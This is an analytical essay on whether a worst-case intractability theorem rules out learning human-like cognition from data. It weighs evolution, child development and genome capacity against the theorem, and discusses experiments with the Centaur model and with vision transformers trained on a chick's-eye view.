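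The difficulty of evolution's task depends on how fitness varies from one genome to the next. Suppose a genome has 100 bits. If each bit contributes to fitness separately, a process that changes one bit at a time and keeps every improvement needs only 100 trials. If one sequence is useful and all others are equally useless, nothing guides the search, and finding that sequence takes about 2⁹⁹ trials on average, or 6 × 10²⁹. *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* gives roughly the same figure, 2ⁿ⁻¹ trials for n bits, for finding the optimum when the fitness function could be anything, and calls the result too pessimistic.

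But *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) shows that on many fitness landscapes the time to find a useful sequence grows exponentially with its length, even when selection favours improvements over a broad region around it. So a defender can't rely only on the fact that natural selection works step by step, because the steps also have to be of a kind that keeps the search time manageable.

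Development might make mutations more helpful. In the formal problem of Rich and colleagues, evolution selects rules for action directly, without a genome or a childhood in between. *Adaptation, fitness landscape learning and fast evolution* also finds adaptation hard in a model that leaves out how organisms develop. Real mutations change the instructions for growth, and one such change can alter a whole brain in a coordinated way. For instance, if cells divide once more before they specialize, a region can end up with twice as many cells, connected by the same rules as before. One such mutation could replace many separate changes, but nobody has shown that this makes the general problem tractable.

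### Two papers, two conclusions

Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan and Iris van Rooij co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the one with the Ingenia Theorem. The two theorems are compatible because each concerns the worst case of a different problem, but the two papers draw different kinds of conclusions from them.

In 2020 they assumed that minds exist and concluded that the theories had not yet explained how. They doubt that evolution made all of cognition tractable. They think it more plausible that evolution made it partly tractable and left the mind to configure its own strategies. They also suspect that the world is "friendly" to cognition, and perhaps to evolution too, meaning that it tends to present solvable tasks. They add that this suggests where to look for an explanation but does not yet provide one.

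*Why is scaling up models of language evolution hard?* (Woensdregt, Spike and colleagues, 2021), which de Haan and van Rooij also co-wrote, applies the same reasoning to culture. In the model it analyses, each child adopts the most probable vocabulary given what it has heard and its own biases. With 50 words and 25 things to talk about, there are 2¹²⁵⁰ possible vocabularies, or about 10³⁷⁶, because each word may or may not apply to each thing. All of human evolution could have tested only a negligible fraction of these. The child's task is NP-hard even if the child hears just one use of a word.

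But people do pass on languages. Woensdregt and colleagues therefore conclude that the model is incomplete, and advise looking for constraints that make the task tractable. Their theorem covers a wide range of biases and ways of speaking, and a child who faces only some of these may have a much easier task. Such constraints, they write, would explain how languages of realistic size could have evolved.

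In 2024, van Rooij and colleagues concluded from a theorem of the same type that engineers cannot succeed. They could defend treating the two cases differently by saying that we know evolution and children have succeeded, whereas nobody has built a human-like mind, so there is no success to explain. This is a good reason to revise a theory of children and not a theory of engineers, but it doesn't justify treating a worst-case theorem as settling one particular case. Following the 2021 reasoning, the next step would be to look for constraints on human behaviour that make it easier to learn. If the world has made it possible for evolution to produce minds, the distribution of human behaviour may well have such constraints, and the theorem doesn't rule them out.

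### What a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The amount of information it holds for building the brain must be smaller, because much of the genome is repetitive and the rest is also used to build the other parts of the body.

An adult brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. *Lost in translation* points out that even one bit per synapse would take 10¹⁴ bits, about 16,000 times what the genome can hold. A list of where each connection leads would take nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, because identifying one of some 86 billion nerve cells takes about 36 bits.

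A small enough brain doesn't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 synapses. Naming the cells at both ends of a synapse takes about 17 bits, so the full list takes about 15 kilobytes, and the worm's genome can hold about 25 megabytes. *A critique of pure learning* therefore says the worm's genome can specify every connection, whereas the genome of a larger animal has to contain wiring rules.

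The comparison rules out the idea that the genome lists the connections of a finished mind and the body merely puts them in place. But experience need not supply everything the genome can't list, because a short rule can specify many connections. For example, "connect each cell to its hundred nearest neighbours" would specify trillions of connections in a brain of human size. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) explores this possibility with compressed "genomes" for artificial neural networks.

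*Lost in translation* infers from the gap that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. That would follow only if the wiring were too irregular for short rules to produce. The synapses could store 10¹⁴ bits, but a brain wired by a simple rule would contain far less information. Some of the irregularity may also come from chance events during growth, from which the child learns nothing. We can't determine from a count of bits how much of the wiring comes from rules, chance or experience.

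A shortage of space in the genome also doesn't explain why children have to learn their language. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that a speaker's knowledge of English takes 12 million bits, which is 1.5 megabytes, or 0.2 per cent of what the genome could hold. A better explanation is that vocabularies change within centuries, much faster than a population's genes could follow, and that a child can learn the current vocabulary from the people around it.

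A genome of human length has about 10 to the power of 1.9 billion possible sequences. If evolution had searched them blindly, it would have got nowhere, even with hundreds of millions of years and the countless quadrillions of animals that *A critique of pure learning* mentions. Unless our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky, useful sequences must have been reachable through a series of smaller improvements.

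### One planet where it worked

Luck is central to Guerzhoy's argument, which holds that if producing beings with language is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy prefers the first option because doubt about P ≠ NP is merely uncommon among experts.

The argument applies to the Earth as a single physical system, so defenders of the developmental reply cannot answer it by attributing the work to evolution instead of the child. But the case that arose on Earth may have been an easy one.

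As with the courier's trip through eight towns, one success also can't show how the work grows with the size of the problem. Suppose one process takes n³ steps and another takes 2^(n/10). At n = 100, the first takes a million steps and the second, though exponential, takes only 1,024. At n = 1,000, the first takes a billion and the second about 10³⁰. Someone who knew only that the task was finished at n = 100 couldn't tell which process had done it. So our existence doesn't show that finding minds is tractable in general.

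Another answer to Guerzhoy is that evolution had no target. Any particular deal of the cards in bridge has a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10²⁸, yet nobody is amazed when it comes up, because no particular deal was needed. Similarly, even if exactly our species was very unlikely to evolve, some species that thinks and talks may not have been. A blind search through 2¹⁰⁰ programs has practically no chance of success if only one of them will work, but it needs only about a million trials if 2⁸⁰ of them will.

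This doesn't weaken the theorem of Rich and colleagues, in which any architecture that scores well enough is acceptable, but it does help a defender of the feasibility claim. Evolution had no samples of human behaviour and did not have to match it, while Ingenia has to match what people already do. Human evolution is therefore not in itself an example of AI-by-Learning, and can't refute the claim that such learning is infeasible.

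A defender could also accept that we were lucky. Guerzhoy mentions a possible selection effect. Creatures who wonder about their origins exist only where evolution has produced them, so they will find that it succeeded however small the chances were. If so, we can infer very little about those chances from our own existence.

But extreme luck requires very many attempts. Suppose the chance of success on each planet is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ and the observable universe has 10²⁴ planets. The chance of success on at least one of them is about one in a million, so success would be likely only if the universe were much larger than the part we can see.

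The selection effect also applies only to what had to happen for us to exist. Crows and octopuses solve problems too, and their last common ancestors with us had much simpler brains. We would presumably exist even if the crow and octopus lineages had kept simple brains, so their abilities suggest that evolution can produce some flexible minds without extreme luck. As far as we know, language has evolved only once, so this argument doesn't extend to it.

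A selection effect also cannot explain why children succeed. More than 100 million children are born each year, and nearly all of them acquire a human mind. A lucky accident could have produced the endowment they inherit, but it has since worked in billions of children.

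## If the proof does not apply to children, does it apply to any machine?

A child's endowment works, however evolution produced it. Engineers can give a machine an endowment too, and choose what it contains. According to the irrelevance charge, defenders of the Ingenia Theorem therefore face a dilemma: either children acquire human cognition by learning from samples of human behaviour, or they do not.

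- Suppose they do. Then a process that uses realistic resources does what the feasibility claim calls infeasible, so the claim is false.
- Suppose they don't. Then something about children must put them outside the theorem, such as their built-in structure, their richer input or the lack of a target. A machine with the same feature would be outside the theorem as well.

In neither case does the theorem give engineers a reason to expect failure.

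Critics have mostly argued that children refute the claim. In mpweiher's Hacker News thread, the commenter numeri wrote that the proof would also show that no child could ever learn to behave like an adult. Another, jjk166, replied to the prediction that natural resources would run out long before machine learning produced a human-level machine by saying that the counterexample was in the author's skull. When someone asked whether this meant that the brain learns through machine learning, jjk166 answered that it does by definition, because "machine learning" covers any method by which a machine can learn as a brain does. One could decide not to call the brain a machine, but its methods would still be learning algorithms.

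The closest published argument is Guerzhoy's, that physical processes on Earth have produced talking beings, though it concerns the whole history of life and not a single childhood. *10 quick takes about AGI*, which is older than the theorem, points out more generally that a person or an AI system may find a way to avoid a hard problem altogether, so a proof that the problem is hard need not limit what they can do.

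The other half of the dilemma, about children who don't learn from samples, is a reconstruction, because none of these critics asks whether a machine could have the features that might exempt a child. A commenter called nerdbert comes close while defending the paper, saying that it excludes only machine learning and that human-level intelligence could come about in other ways. Anyone who defends the paper this way has already accepted that some machines are outside the theorem.

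### Could a machine have what children have?

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that engineers should try to write a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's. The reasoning, according to a presidential column from the Association for Psychological Science, is that adults may have particular kinds of knowledge, but children construct that knowledge from experience. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from writing the child program. Van Rooij and co-authors accept computationalism, so they should grant that some program could do what a child's built-in structure does. Engineers might take centuries to work out that structure, but they can study real children and brains, whereas Ingenia has only samples of behaviour in the formal problem.

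Richer input is easier to supply. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI* describes how babies choose what to look at and when to look away, and how they pursue their own goals as soon as they can act. A robot could likewise choose where to point its camera, experiment with objects and ask what they are called. People may answer a robot less patiently than they answer a toddler. That would be a real obstacle, but it is not part of the theorem.

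No machine can share a child's advantage of having no target to match, because that advantage consists in having human parents, but it lies only in how we label the result.

So a machine could have any of the features that might make things easier for a child. If the proof doesn't apply to such a machine, that removes one reason to doubt that anyone can build it, but it isn't evidence that anyone will.

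### Five ways to build a mind

A defender could still answer the charge by drawing a line with children on one side and machines on the other. Five projects, some of which are everyday practice and some of which nobody has carried out, can serve as test cases:

- **Next-word training.** A neural network reads text that people have written and learns to predict each word from the words before it.
- **Reinforcement learning from task outcomes.** A system attempts a task, such as writing a program that passes certain tests, and training makes whatever led to success more likely. Nobody has to show it how a person would do the task.
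- **Self-play.** A system plays a game against copies of itself and learns from the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero did this in 2017 with chess, shogi and Go, starting from the rules alone.
- **A simulated developing brain.** A computer simulates the growth of a brain from a fertilized egg and connects it to a body, and people then bring it up.
- **A copied brain.** Engineers scan an adult's brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer.

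### A line by input

Perhaps the theorem concerns only systems that learn from samples of human behaviour. The text supports this reading well, since the formal problem gives Ingenia only samples and a size limit. Van Rooij and colleagues also describe the task as constructing human-like AI from human data when they introduce the problem.

Next-word training clearly falls within this line. The text so far is the situation, and the next word is the behaviour. For a text with words w₁ to w_T, training tries to make the sum

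−Σ log₂ p(w_t | w₁ … w_(t−1))

as small as possible, where p is the probability that the network gives to the word that actually came next. A word to which it gave a probability of 1/4 adds 2 bits to the sum, and a word to which it gave 1/2 adds only 1 bit. So the network does better the more closely its predictions match what people write.

The proof does not apply to self-play, because the system never sees a person play. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning from task outcomes, unless the system starts as a network already trained on human text. Nor does it apply to a copied brain, because the engineers copy anatomy and do not need any record of what the person did.

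But a child learning to talk falls on the same side of the line as next-word training. The child learns words from what other people say, and a simulated developing brain would have to do the same. Such a brain might grow the early stages of vision without any samples of human behaviour, but it would need to hear people speak Japanese before it could speak it. The line therefore separates some ways of acquiring a capacity from others, but not children from machines.

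A defender could narrow the theorem to systems that learn only from samples of human behaviour. This would exclude children, who also learn by handling objects and seeing what happens. But it would also exclude a language model that could run a program and see the result, or any system that an engineer had equipped to learn from a camera.

### A line by mechanism

The theorem covers growth as well as search, because van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia use "any means or methods". So the defender also can't exempt children but not machines by arguing that a child's mind grows, while training a network looks like a search through possible settings.

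The proof depends only on what a method produces, not how it works, so the defender can't solve this by deleting a sentence from the paper. If a computer could quickly simulate an embryo that took in samples and matured into a program, the proof would show that this embryo also fails on some combination of distribution and size limit.

It is also unclear what would count as search. Engineers usually train a network by adjusting its numbers step by step, not by testing candidates one by one. A definition of search broad enough to include this also includes growth, while a narrower one excludes most of the machines that the defender wanted to include.

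One could argue that children and machines differ physically. When a commenter in the thread asked how nature had solved a problem that no polynomial-time method can solve, another suggested that nature had not treated it as a discrete computational problem. If brains grew by a process that no computer could imitate efficiently, children really would differ from computers. However, van Rooij and colleagues assume that cognition is computation, and anyone who drops this assumption to save the feasibility claim needs evidence for such a process. Another commenter mentioned that some people suspect that the brain uses quantum mechanics. Even this might not help, because most specialists believe that quantum computers can't solve NP-hard problems quickly either. With a slightly stronger assumption, the theorem would hold for quantum learners too.

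### A line by aim

Ingenia's machine has to behave as people do, so perhaps the theorem is about matching human behaviour, not building a capable system.

Human-like behavior and human-level ability are different goals. If someone asks for the product of two twenty-digit numbers within a second, a human-like response is to laugh or refuse. A calculator gives the right answer, which a person would almost never do, so it is more capable than a person at this task but less human-like. The formal condition that Van Rooij and colleagues use requires only human likeness, although they write of "human(-like or -level)" cognition as if one argument could deal with both. A system could reach or exceed the human level at science or engineering without behaving like a person, and the theorem does not apply to such a system.

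Drawing the line by aim thus means that the proof doesn't apply to self-play or to reinforcement learning based on task outcomes. It does apply to next-word training if the goal is to match what people write. But a company may want this match only as a step towards a useful product, which doesn't have to keep writing the way people do.

Children again pose a problem, because a child who wants others to understand her tries to use words as they do, and in this respect she aims to match human behaviour. The formal condition depends only on the outcome, so she would meet it even without trying.

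The line also includes brain copying, because the engineers want the copy to behave like the person they scanned. But the theorem gives no reason to think that copying is hard. Copying a program takes time proportional to its length, however long the program took to find, just as anyone can copy out a proof that took a mathematician ten years to write.

| Case | By input: does it learn from samples of human behaviour? | By mechanism: does it search? | By aim: does it try to match human behaviour? |
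|---|---|---|---|
| A child | Yes, for much of language | No, if growth is not search | Yes, when it tries to talk like others |
| Next-word training | Yes | Yes, in the broad sense | Yes, though perhaps only as a step |
| Reinforcement learning from task outcomes | No, unless it starts from human text | Yes | No |
| Self-play | No | Yes | No |
| Simulated developing brain | Yes, once people talk to it | No, if growth is not search | Yes |
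| Copied brain | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" means the case falls within the line. Only the line by mechanism excludes children entirely while including ordinary training, and the proof can't support that line. Even if the defender could justify it, it would also exclude a simulated child, so it wouldn't show that human-like machines are infeasible.

### Outside the theorem and still out of reach

There are other reasons to doubt some of these projects. The commenter nox101 argued that, since brains exist, people will inevitably replicate one, even if they have to simulate every atom. A human brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, and tracking their movements takes around 10¹⁵ time steps per simulated second. Even at one operation per atom per step, simulating one second of thought would take 10⁴¹ operations. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ years,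 some 200,000 times the age of the universe.

Complexity theorists would still call this crude simulation tractable, because the number of operations grows only in proportion to the number of atoms and the length of time simulated. So calling a task tractable doesn't mean that anyone could carry it out in practice, and an intractable task can still be manageable at the sizes that matter.

A less detailed simulation would need far less computation. Suppose it is enough to update each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses a thousand times a second, with one operation per update. Simulating a second of thought would then take 10¹⁷ operations, which the same supercomputer could perform in a tenth of a second. But nobody knows how much detail a working simulation needs, or all the rules by which real synapses change.

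In the same discussion, a commenter called threeseed objected that quantum theory makes it impossible to measure an object without disturbing it, which would make a complex object hard to replicate. Another, simonh, replied that this matters only if the brain relies on quantum effects, and that nature already produces working brains in large numbers. The second point is a good answer for building a new brain but a weaker one for copying a particular person's brain, since nature has never reproduced one person's memories. All of these difficulties concern physics and brain science, and neither side can settle them by appealing to the Ingenia Theorem.

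### Was the target only inevitability?

Perhaps the best answer to the charge is that it mistakes the target. Van Rooij and colleagues set out to refute the claim that human-level AI is inevitable and near, and someone who disputes a promise of success does not have to explain why children succeed. Their argument goes as follows:

1. We can treat the building of a human-like AI as a search for an object in a space of possibilities.
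2. To claim that this search is bound to succeed in practice is to claim that one has a tractable procedure that provably finds the object if it exists.
3. By the Ingenia Theorem, there is no such procedure.
4. So the claim of inevitability is false.

This does put the burden of proof where it belongs, on any company that calls its success inevitable. The existence of children does not justify that claim by itself. In 1500, people could see from birds that flight was possible, but they had no reason to expect an aeroplane by 1510.

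But Premise 2 is too strong. In 1947 George Dantzig devised the simplex method, which finds the best way to divide limited resources, for example the cheapest mix of animal feeds that meets certain nutritional needs. Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that the number of steps can double with each additional variable. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found the first method for such problems that was provably fast in all cases. By then, businesses had relied on Dantzig's method for decades, and planners who promised an answer by the end of the day usually delivered it. Their confidence came from experience with the problems that businesses actually have.

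Parents can be nearly certain that their baby will learn to talk, even though they have no proof that the baby's method is tractable. Similarly, Guerzhoy expects that if a human-level language system ever appears, it will probably do so before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

Premise 3 faces a difficulty that recurs throughout the dispute. The theorem rules out a method that works for every distribution, not one that works for the human distribution. Even if we grant the entire argument, its conclusion is only that success is not certain. Success could still be very likely, so a defender who retreats to this position has given up the feasibility claim. Children then pose no problem for the position, but its defender can no longer tell engineers that they will fail.

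### The position in 2026

Van Rooij and Guest have not retreated in this way. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*), they warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds, treating them as theories of the mind, and trying to automate cognitive science. Their case against the first rests on the theorem. They repeat that existing AI systems, and any that people can make in the short term, are decoys. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij adds that no amount of training will bring AI systems even close to human-level cognition. These claims about what will happen are much stronger than a denial that success is certain.

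The 2026 article's wording is narrower than the 2024 paper's in one respect. The 2024 abstract calls creating systems with human-like cognition intractable in itself, whereas the 2026 article refers to creating them through machine learning and describes its opponents as people who expect enough human data to produce human-level behaviour. This comes close to limiting the proof to systems that learn from human data. Such a limit would not rule out a copied brain, but it would again raise the question of whether the proof applies to children, since they learn language from other people. The article never mentions such children.

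Some of its advice would be sound even if the feasibility claim were false. People could predict the tides from tables long before they could explain them by the moon's gravity, and a system could likewise predict what people do without explaining why they do it. Van Rooij and Guest also see a useful role for AI in psychology. According to the published abstract of *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, this includes studying the scope and limits of computational models of cognition.

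Van Rooij and Guest's advice to scientists weakens their case against engineers. They hold that generating theories of cognition is itself provably intractable, citing a 2021 paper by Patricia Rich, van Rooij and others. Yet they still advise psychologists to propose theories, many of which will be badly wrong, to analyse where each one fails, and to advance one small step at a time. If scientists can make progress on an intractable problem without a guaranteed procedure, engineers may be able to as well. Van Rooij and Guest could answer that such progress is slow. That would be a fair reply to a company that promises a human-level machine next year, but it wouldn't show that building one would take longer than the sun will last.

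### Building a mind piece by piece

Engineers who can't build a whole mind at once might build vision, memory, planning and language separately and then join them. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this can't be tractable either. Even if engineers could quickly make approximate models of all the parts, they couldn't join them quickly, because they would then have a fast way to model the whole of cognition, which would contradict the theorem.

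This is correct as a statement about all distributions. No fast method can split every learning problem into easy parts and quickly combine the results. But the argument adds nothing to the theorem, so it can't show that the human mind in particular resists division. It also assumes that whoever builds the parts has only the samples that Ingenia has. People who work on one part at a time often have more information, which can make a great difference.

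For noisy parity with 1,000 bits, the best known method needs roughly 10³⁰ steps to find which bits the hidden rule selects.

Now suppose that each sample also includes a running record, after every bit, of whether the count of selected 1s so far is odd or even. Each entry in this record is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. To test whether the rule selects the 40th bit, the learner takes the samples in which that bit is 1 and compares the entries just before and just after it. The two entries should differ if the rule selects the bit and agree if it doesn't. The comparison gives the wrong answer when exactly one of the entries is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. With 200 samples, the 40th bit is 1 in about 100 of them, and a majority vote among these will almost never be wrong. Testing all 1,000 bits this way takes about 100,000 comparisons.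 To combine the results, the learner only has to list the selected bits.

Here the parts are easy to learn and easy to join, although the whole is extremely hard to learn from final answers alone. This doesn't contradict the hardness of noisy parity, because the learner received more information than the formal problem provides. People often show their working too, as when a teacher writes down the carried digit in a long addition or a cook explains why the onions go in first. The piecemeal argument doesn't address how much of human thought becomes visible in this way, which is an open question.

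A better reason to doubt that a mind divides neatly into separate abilities is that almost anything a person knows may turn out to matter to almost anything else. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that a chess player can also wonder why an opponent has angrily left the room, and may later use the episode in a novel. Separate programs for playing chess, reading emotions and writing fiction would not do this merely because they were installed on the same computer.

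The philosopher Jerry Fodor emphasized this difficulty, which is a form of the frame problem. Guerzhoy notes that the general problem is intractable, but classes Fodor's argument among those that show only that human-level language *may* be intractable, because Fodor does not claim that people always solve the problem exactly. When the doorbell rings, people consider a few likely visitors without checking every belief they hold for relevance, and they are sometimes wrong. Whatever makes an imperfect solution good enough for people might also make one good enough for a machine, so this version of the piecemeal argument faces the same dilemma as the theorem.

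### What a builder can learn from the theorem

The theorem implies that every fast method fails on some problems, so engineers need an inductive bias that suits the problem at hand.

Faster computers are a poor substitute for a better bias. If the running time doubles with each additional bit, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more bits in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A better bias can remove the doubling, as it does for linear rules when the samples contain no errors.

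The theorem does not show which bias suits human behaviour or how hard it is to find one. Guerzhoy compares this to an old problem about induction, or drawing general conclusions from past cases. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that logic alone can't guarantee that the future will resemble the past. Whether learning from examples works therefore depends on what the universe happens to be like. Guerzhoy concludes that anyone who says such learning is impossible in our universe needs evidence about our universe. The same should hold for anyone who says that no machine will learn to behave like a person.

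*10 quick takes about AGI* offers one piece of such evidence. Evolution fit general-purpose reasoning, or a way of learning it within a lifetime, into a small box that needs very little power, so the algorithms can't be too complicated in an absolute sense. A reader objected that evolution had an unimaginable amount of trial and error. The author guessed in reply that repeating the process might take supercomputers the size of a planet or even the solar system, but not a galaxy, running for a few years. If this is the upper limit, it is not very reassuring for engineers, but it applies only to those who repeat evolution's search from the beginning. Engineers can instead study brains, learn from children, or look for a bias that no animal has.

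Engineers also don't need to understand a bias to use it. They can choose a type of network and a training method, then observe how the trained network behaves in new situations to see how well the combination suits people.

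## What do trained machines show?

Centaur, which predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments, is the closest anyone has come to a literal attempt at AI-by-Learning. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on records of human choices.

Their data set, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. In a typical experiment, the participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and has to find out which pays better. The researchers wrote out each session as text. The situation is then everything the participant has read, chosen and won so far, and the behaviour is the next choice. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Training took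 about five days on one graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability Centaur gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44 on the new participants, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64 per cent. It did better than psychologists' specialised models in all but one experiment. They also tested it on experiments that were not in its training data.

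| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines (training had two, or more than three) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None |

On logical reasoning, Centaur improved on Llama but did not clearly succeed, since a typical probability of 19 per cent is about what a guesser would get on a question with five possible answers. Its results in economic games are more informative. Centaur predicted people's moves correctly 64 per cent of the time, but those of an artificial player with matching statistics only 35 per cent of the time, so it had apparently learned something particular to people.

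### Does Centaur meet the theorem's bar?

Some participants choose the left slot machine and some the right, so both choices belong to B_s, the set of things people might do. A program that always chose the left one would behave in a human-like way every time. If the set of all possible behaviours also includes things that nobody does at a slot machine, such as reciting the alphabet, this program does far better than chance without having learned anything about people. Centaur's task is harder because it must predict which of two human-like choices a particular person will make.

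Centaur therefore meets the theorem's low standard, as almost any system would. This still contradicts the statement by van Rooij and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, that the AI systems people produce in practice necessarily fail to meet it. They could answer that psychology experiments are a tiny part of what people do, and that D covers all of it, but a few simple routines, such as returning a greeting, are enough to beat chance over all of D. Van Rooij and Guest later conceded that AI systems may predict what people do on well-circumscribed tasks. That concession could apply to each of these experiments, but it applies less easily to a single system that handles 160 of them and several new ones.

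Centaur is also very different from the learners for which Hirahara proved hardness. In the hard instances, the learner's whole program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation. Binz and colleagues used a version of Llama that stores each of its 70 billion parameters in 4 bits, for a total of 280 billion bits. A session in Psych-101 has at most about 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), or under 560,000 bits at 17 bits per token. The program is therefore about 500,000 times as long as the longest situation.

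None of this refutes the Ingenia Theorem, because success at one size can't show what happens as situations become more detailed. Suppose a method beats chance by 0.1 when a situation takes 1,000 bits to describe. At 10,000 bits, its margin over chance might still be 0.1, or it might be less than one in ten billion if it shrinks like 2^(−n/300), where n is the number of bits. For the same reason, failure at one size does not confirm the theorem.

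Binz and colleagues also trained a smaller version, Minitaur, which did less well on unfamiliar experiments. But Minitaur differs from Centaur in program size, and the theorem is about what happens as situations become more detailed. To study that, one would have to apply the same method to increasingly detailed situations and track its margin. A steady margin would be good evidence that the method can cope with human behaviour, though not a proof.

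### What the critics found

Critics soon found situations in which Centaur behaves very unlike a person. After its release, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested its short-term memory and reaction times (University of Bristol, *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*). According to a news report by O'Grady (2025), quoted in the blog post *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. It would also respond in 1 millisecond if prompted to. Yet Binz and colleagues had found that people take longer over choices for which Centaur's predictions are less certain, so the model does contain some information about human reaction times.

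Nothing in Centaur's design limits its memory to human levels, so it could learn such a limit only from examples. A child doesn't need examples, because it grows a brain that forgets long numbers. This is the best support Centaur offers for the developmental reply. Some of what makes behaviour human comes with a human body rather than from examples. The missing limit is not much of an obstacle for engineers, though, since anyone who knows about it can build it into a machine.

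In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and co-authors add that nobody has tested Centaur severely, and that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, also prefer models that embody a theory, though they think systems like Centaur may help researchers design experiments. The lack of explanation matters to psychologists but is irrelevant to the theorem, which concerns only behaviour.

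*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) distinguishes between predicting a person's next choice and producing a whole session. Suppose someone chooses one slot machine 50 times, then switches to another for 50 more because the payouts have changed. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the program has to produce the whole session itself, it will never switch.

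They gave Centaur a task of this kind, in which one machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and they swapped these rates after 50 rounds. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting choices. When it played by itself, however, it adapted less to the swap than Llama did, and in some runs it stayed with the wrong machine to the end. Here the models were compared with a simple mathematical model of learning, not with people. But Centaur also differed from people in a task where people explore more if they have more rounds left, and it made many more errors than people do when sorting cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning.

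Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur plays the exploration task much as people do, based on its average winnings (54.1 points, against 52.8 for people) and its tendency to try the less familiar machine. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often it chose the better machine as the rounds went by. Because the two groups used different measures, both results may be correct.

The theorem requires only prediction in situations drawn from D, where real people produced the history leading up to each choice. A machine that plays by itself creates its own history, and one odd choice can lead it into situations unlike any in its data. Anything we would ordinarily call a human-like mind has to cope with such situations, so a system could meet the theorem's requirement and still imitate a person poorly.

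Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions that participants received. In the four tasks on which it predicts people best, they either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to press J every time. Centaur still predicted the original participants better than the specialised models did in all four tasks under both conditions, although a person who had read the new instruction would have pressed J. When only the sequence of choices was left, Centaur still beat the specialised models in two of the tasks.

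Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices. People show these patterns too, so a learner that picks them up has learned something about the human distribution. But Centaur must also make some use of the instructions, because it did best with the original ones. It lacks a person's ability to act differently when the instructions change.

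*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) recommends examining the training data carefully before interpreting such scores. One reason for caution is that laboratory tasks may not be typical of life. Carvalho and Lampinen point out that mice usually need 10,000 trials to reach about 67 per cent accuracy in a standard two-choice task, but when free to explore a maze with 63 junctions, they learned the way to a reward after finding it about ten times. Similarly, people remember the objects in a room better after searching among them than after trying to memorize them. So even complete success on Psych-101 might not carry over to everyday situations, which make up most of D.

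### The same view as a chick

Llama had already been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so Centaur can't show what a machine would learn from the experience of a young animal. Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they can't do with a child. In Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University, chicks hatch in darkness and then live alone in a chamber where the only objects are virtual ones on screens.

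In an experiment published in 2013, Wood raised each chick for its first week with a single object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object from a new angle and another showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks generally spent more time with the familiar object, from all 11 new angles. Recognizing it was difficult because a change of angle could alter the image more than a change of object.

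Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded 80,000 images from the viewpoint of a simulated chick that moved around in it. They used the images to train vision transformers, which are relatives of modern language models that process patches of an image in place of words. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, z. Training made the lists for images less than a third of a second apart more similar, and those for other images less similar, by reducing

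−log [(e^(sim(z_t, z_t+1)/τ) + e^(sim(z_t, z_t+2)/τ)) / Σ e^(sim(z_t, z_k)/τ)],

where sim measures similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other images in the batch. Nobody told the network what it was looking at.

To test a trained network, the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart. The classifier learned from views at 11 angles and was tested on a twelfth. All but the smallest network did at least as well as the chicks, and the networks still matched the chicks when the classifier had learned from only one angle. The classifier had 11,000 labelled examples and the chicks had none, but a version without labels also did better than chance.

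The network and the chicks had roughly comparable amounts of experience. The network went through its images 100 times, for a total of 8 million views. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 images a day, or about 3 million in a week. So a machine can learn to recognize an object from much the same material as a chick, with a fairly weak inductive bias. Convolutional networks, whose built-in bias suits images, did 7.3 per cent better than the main type of transformer.

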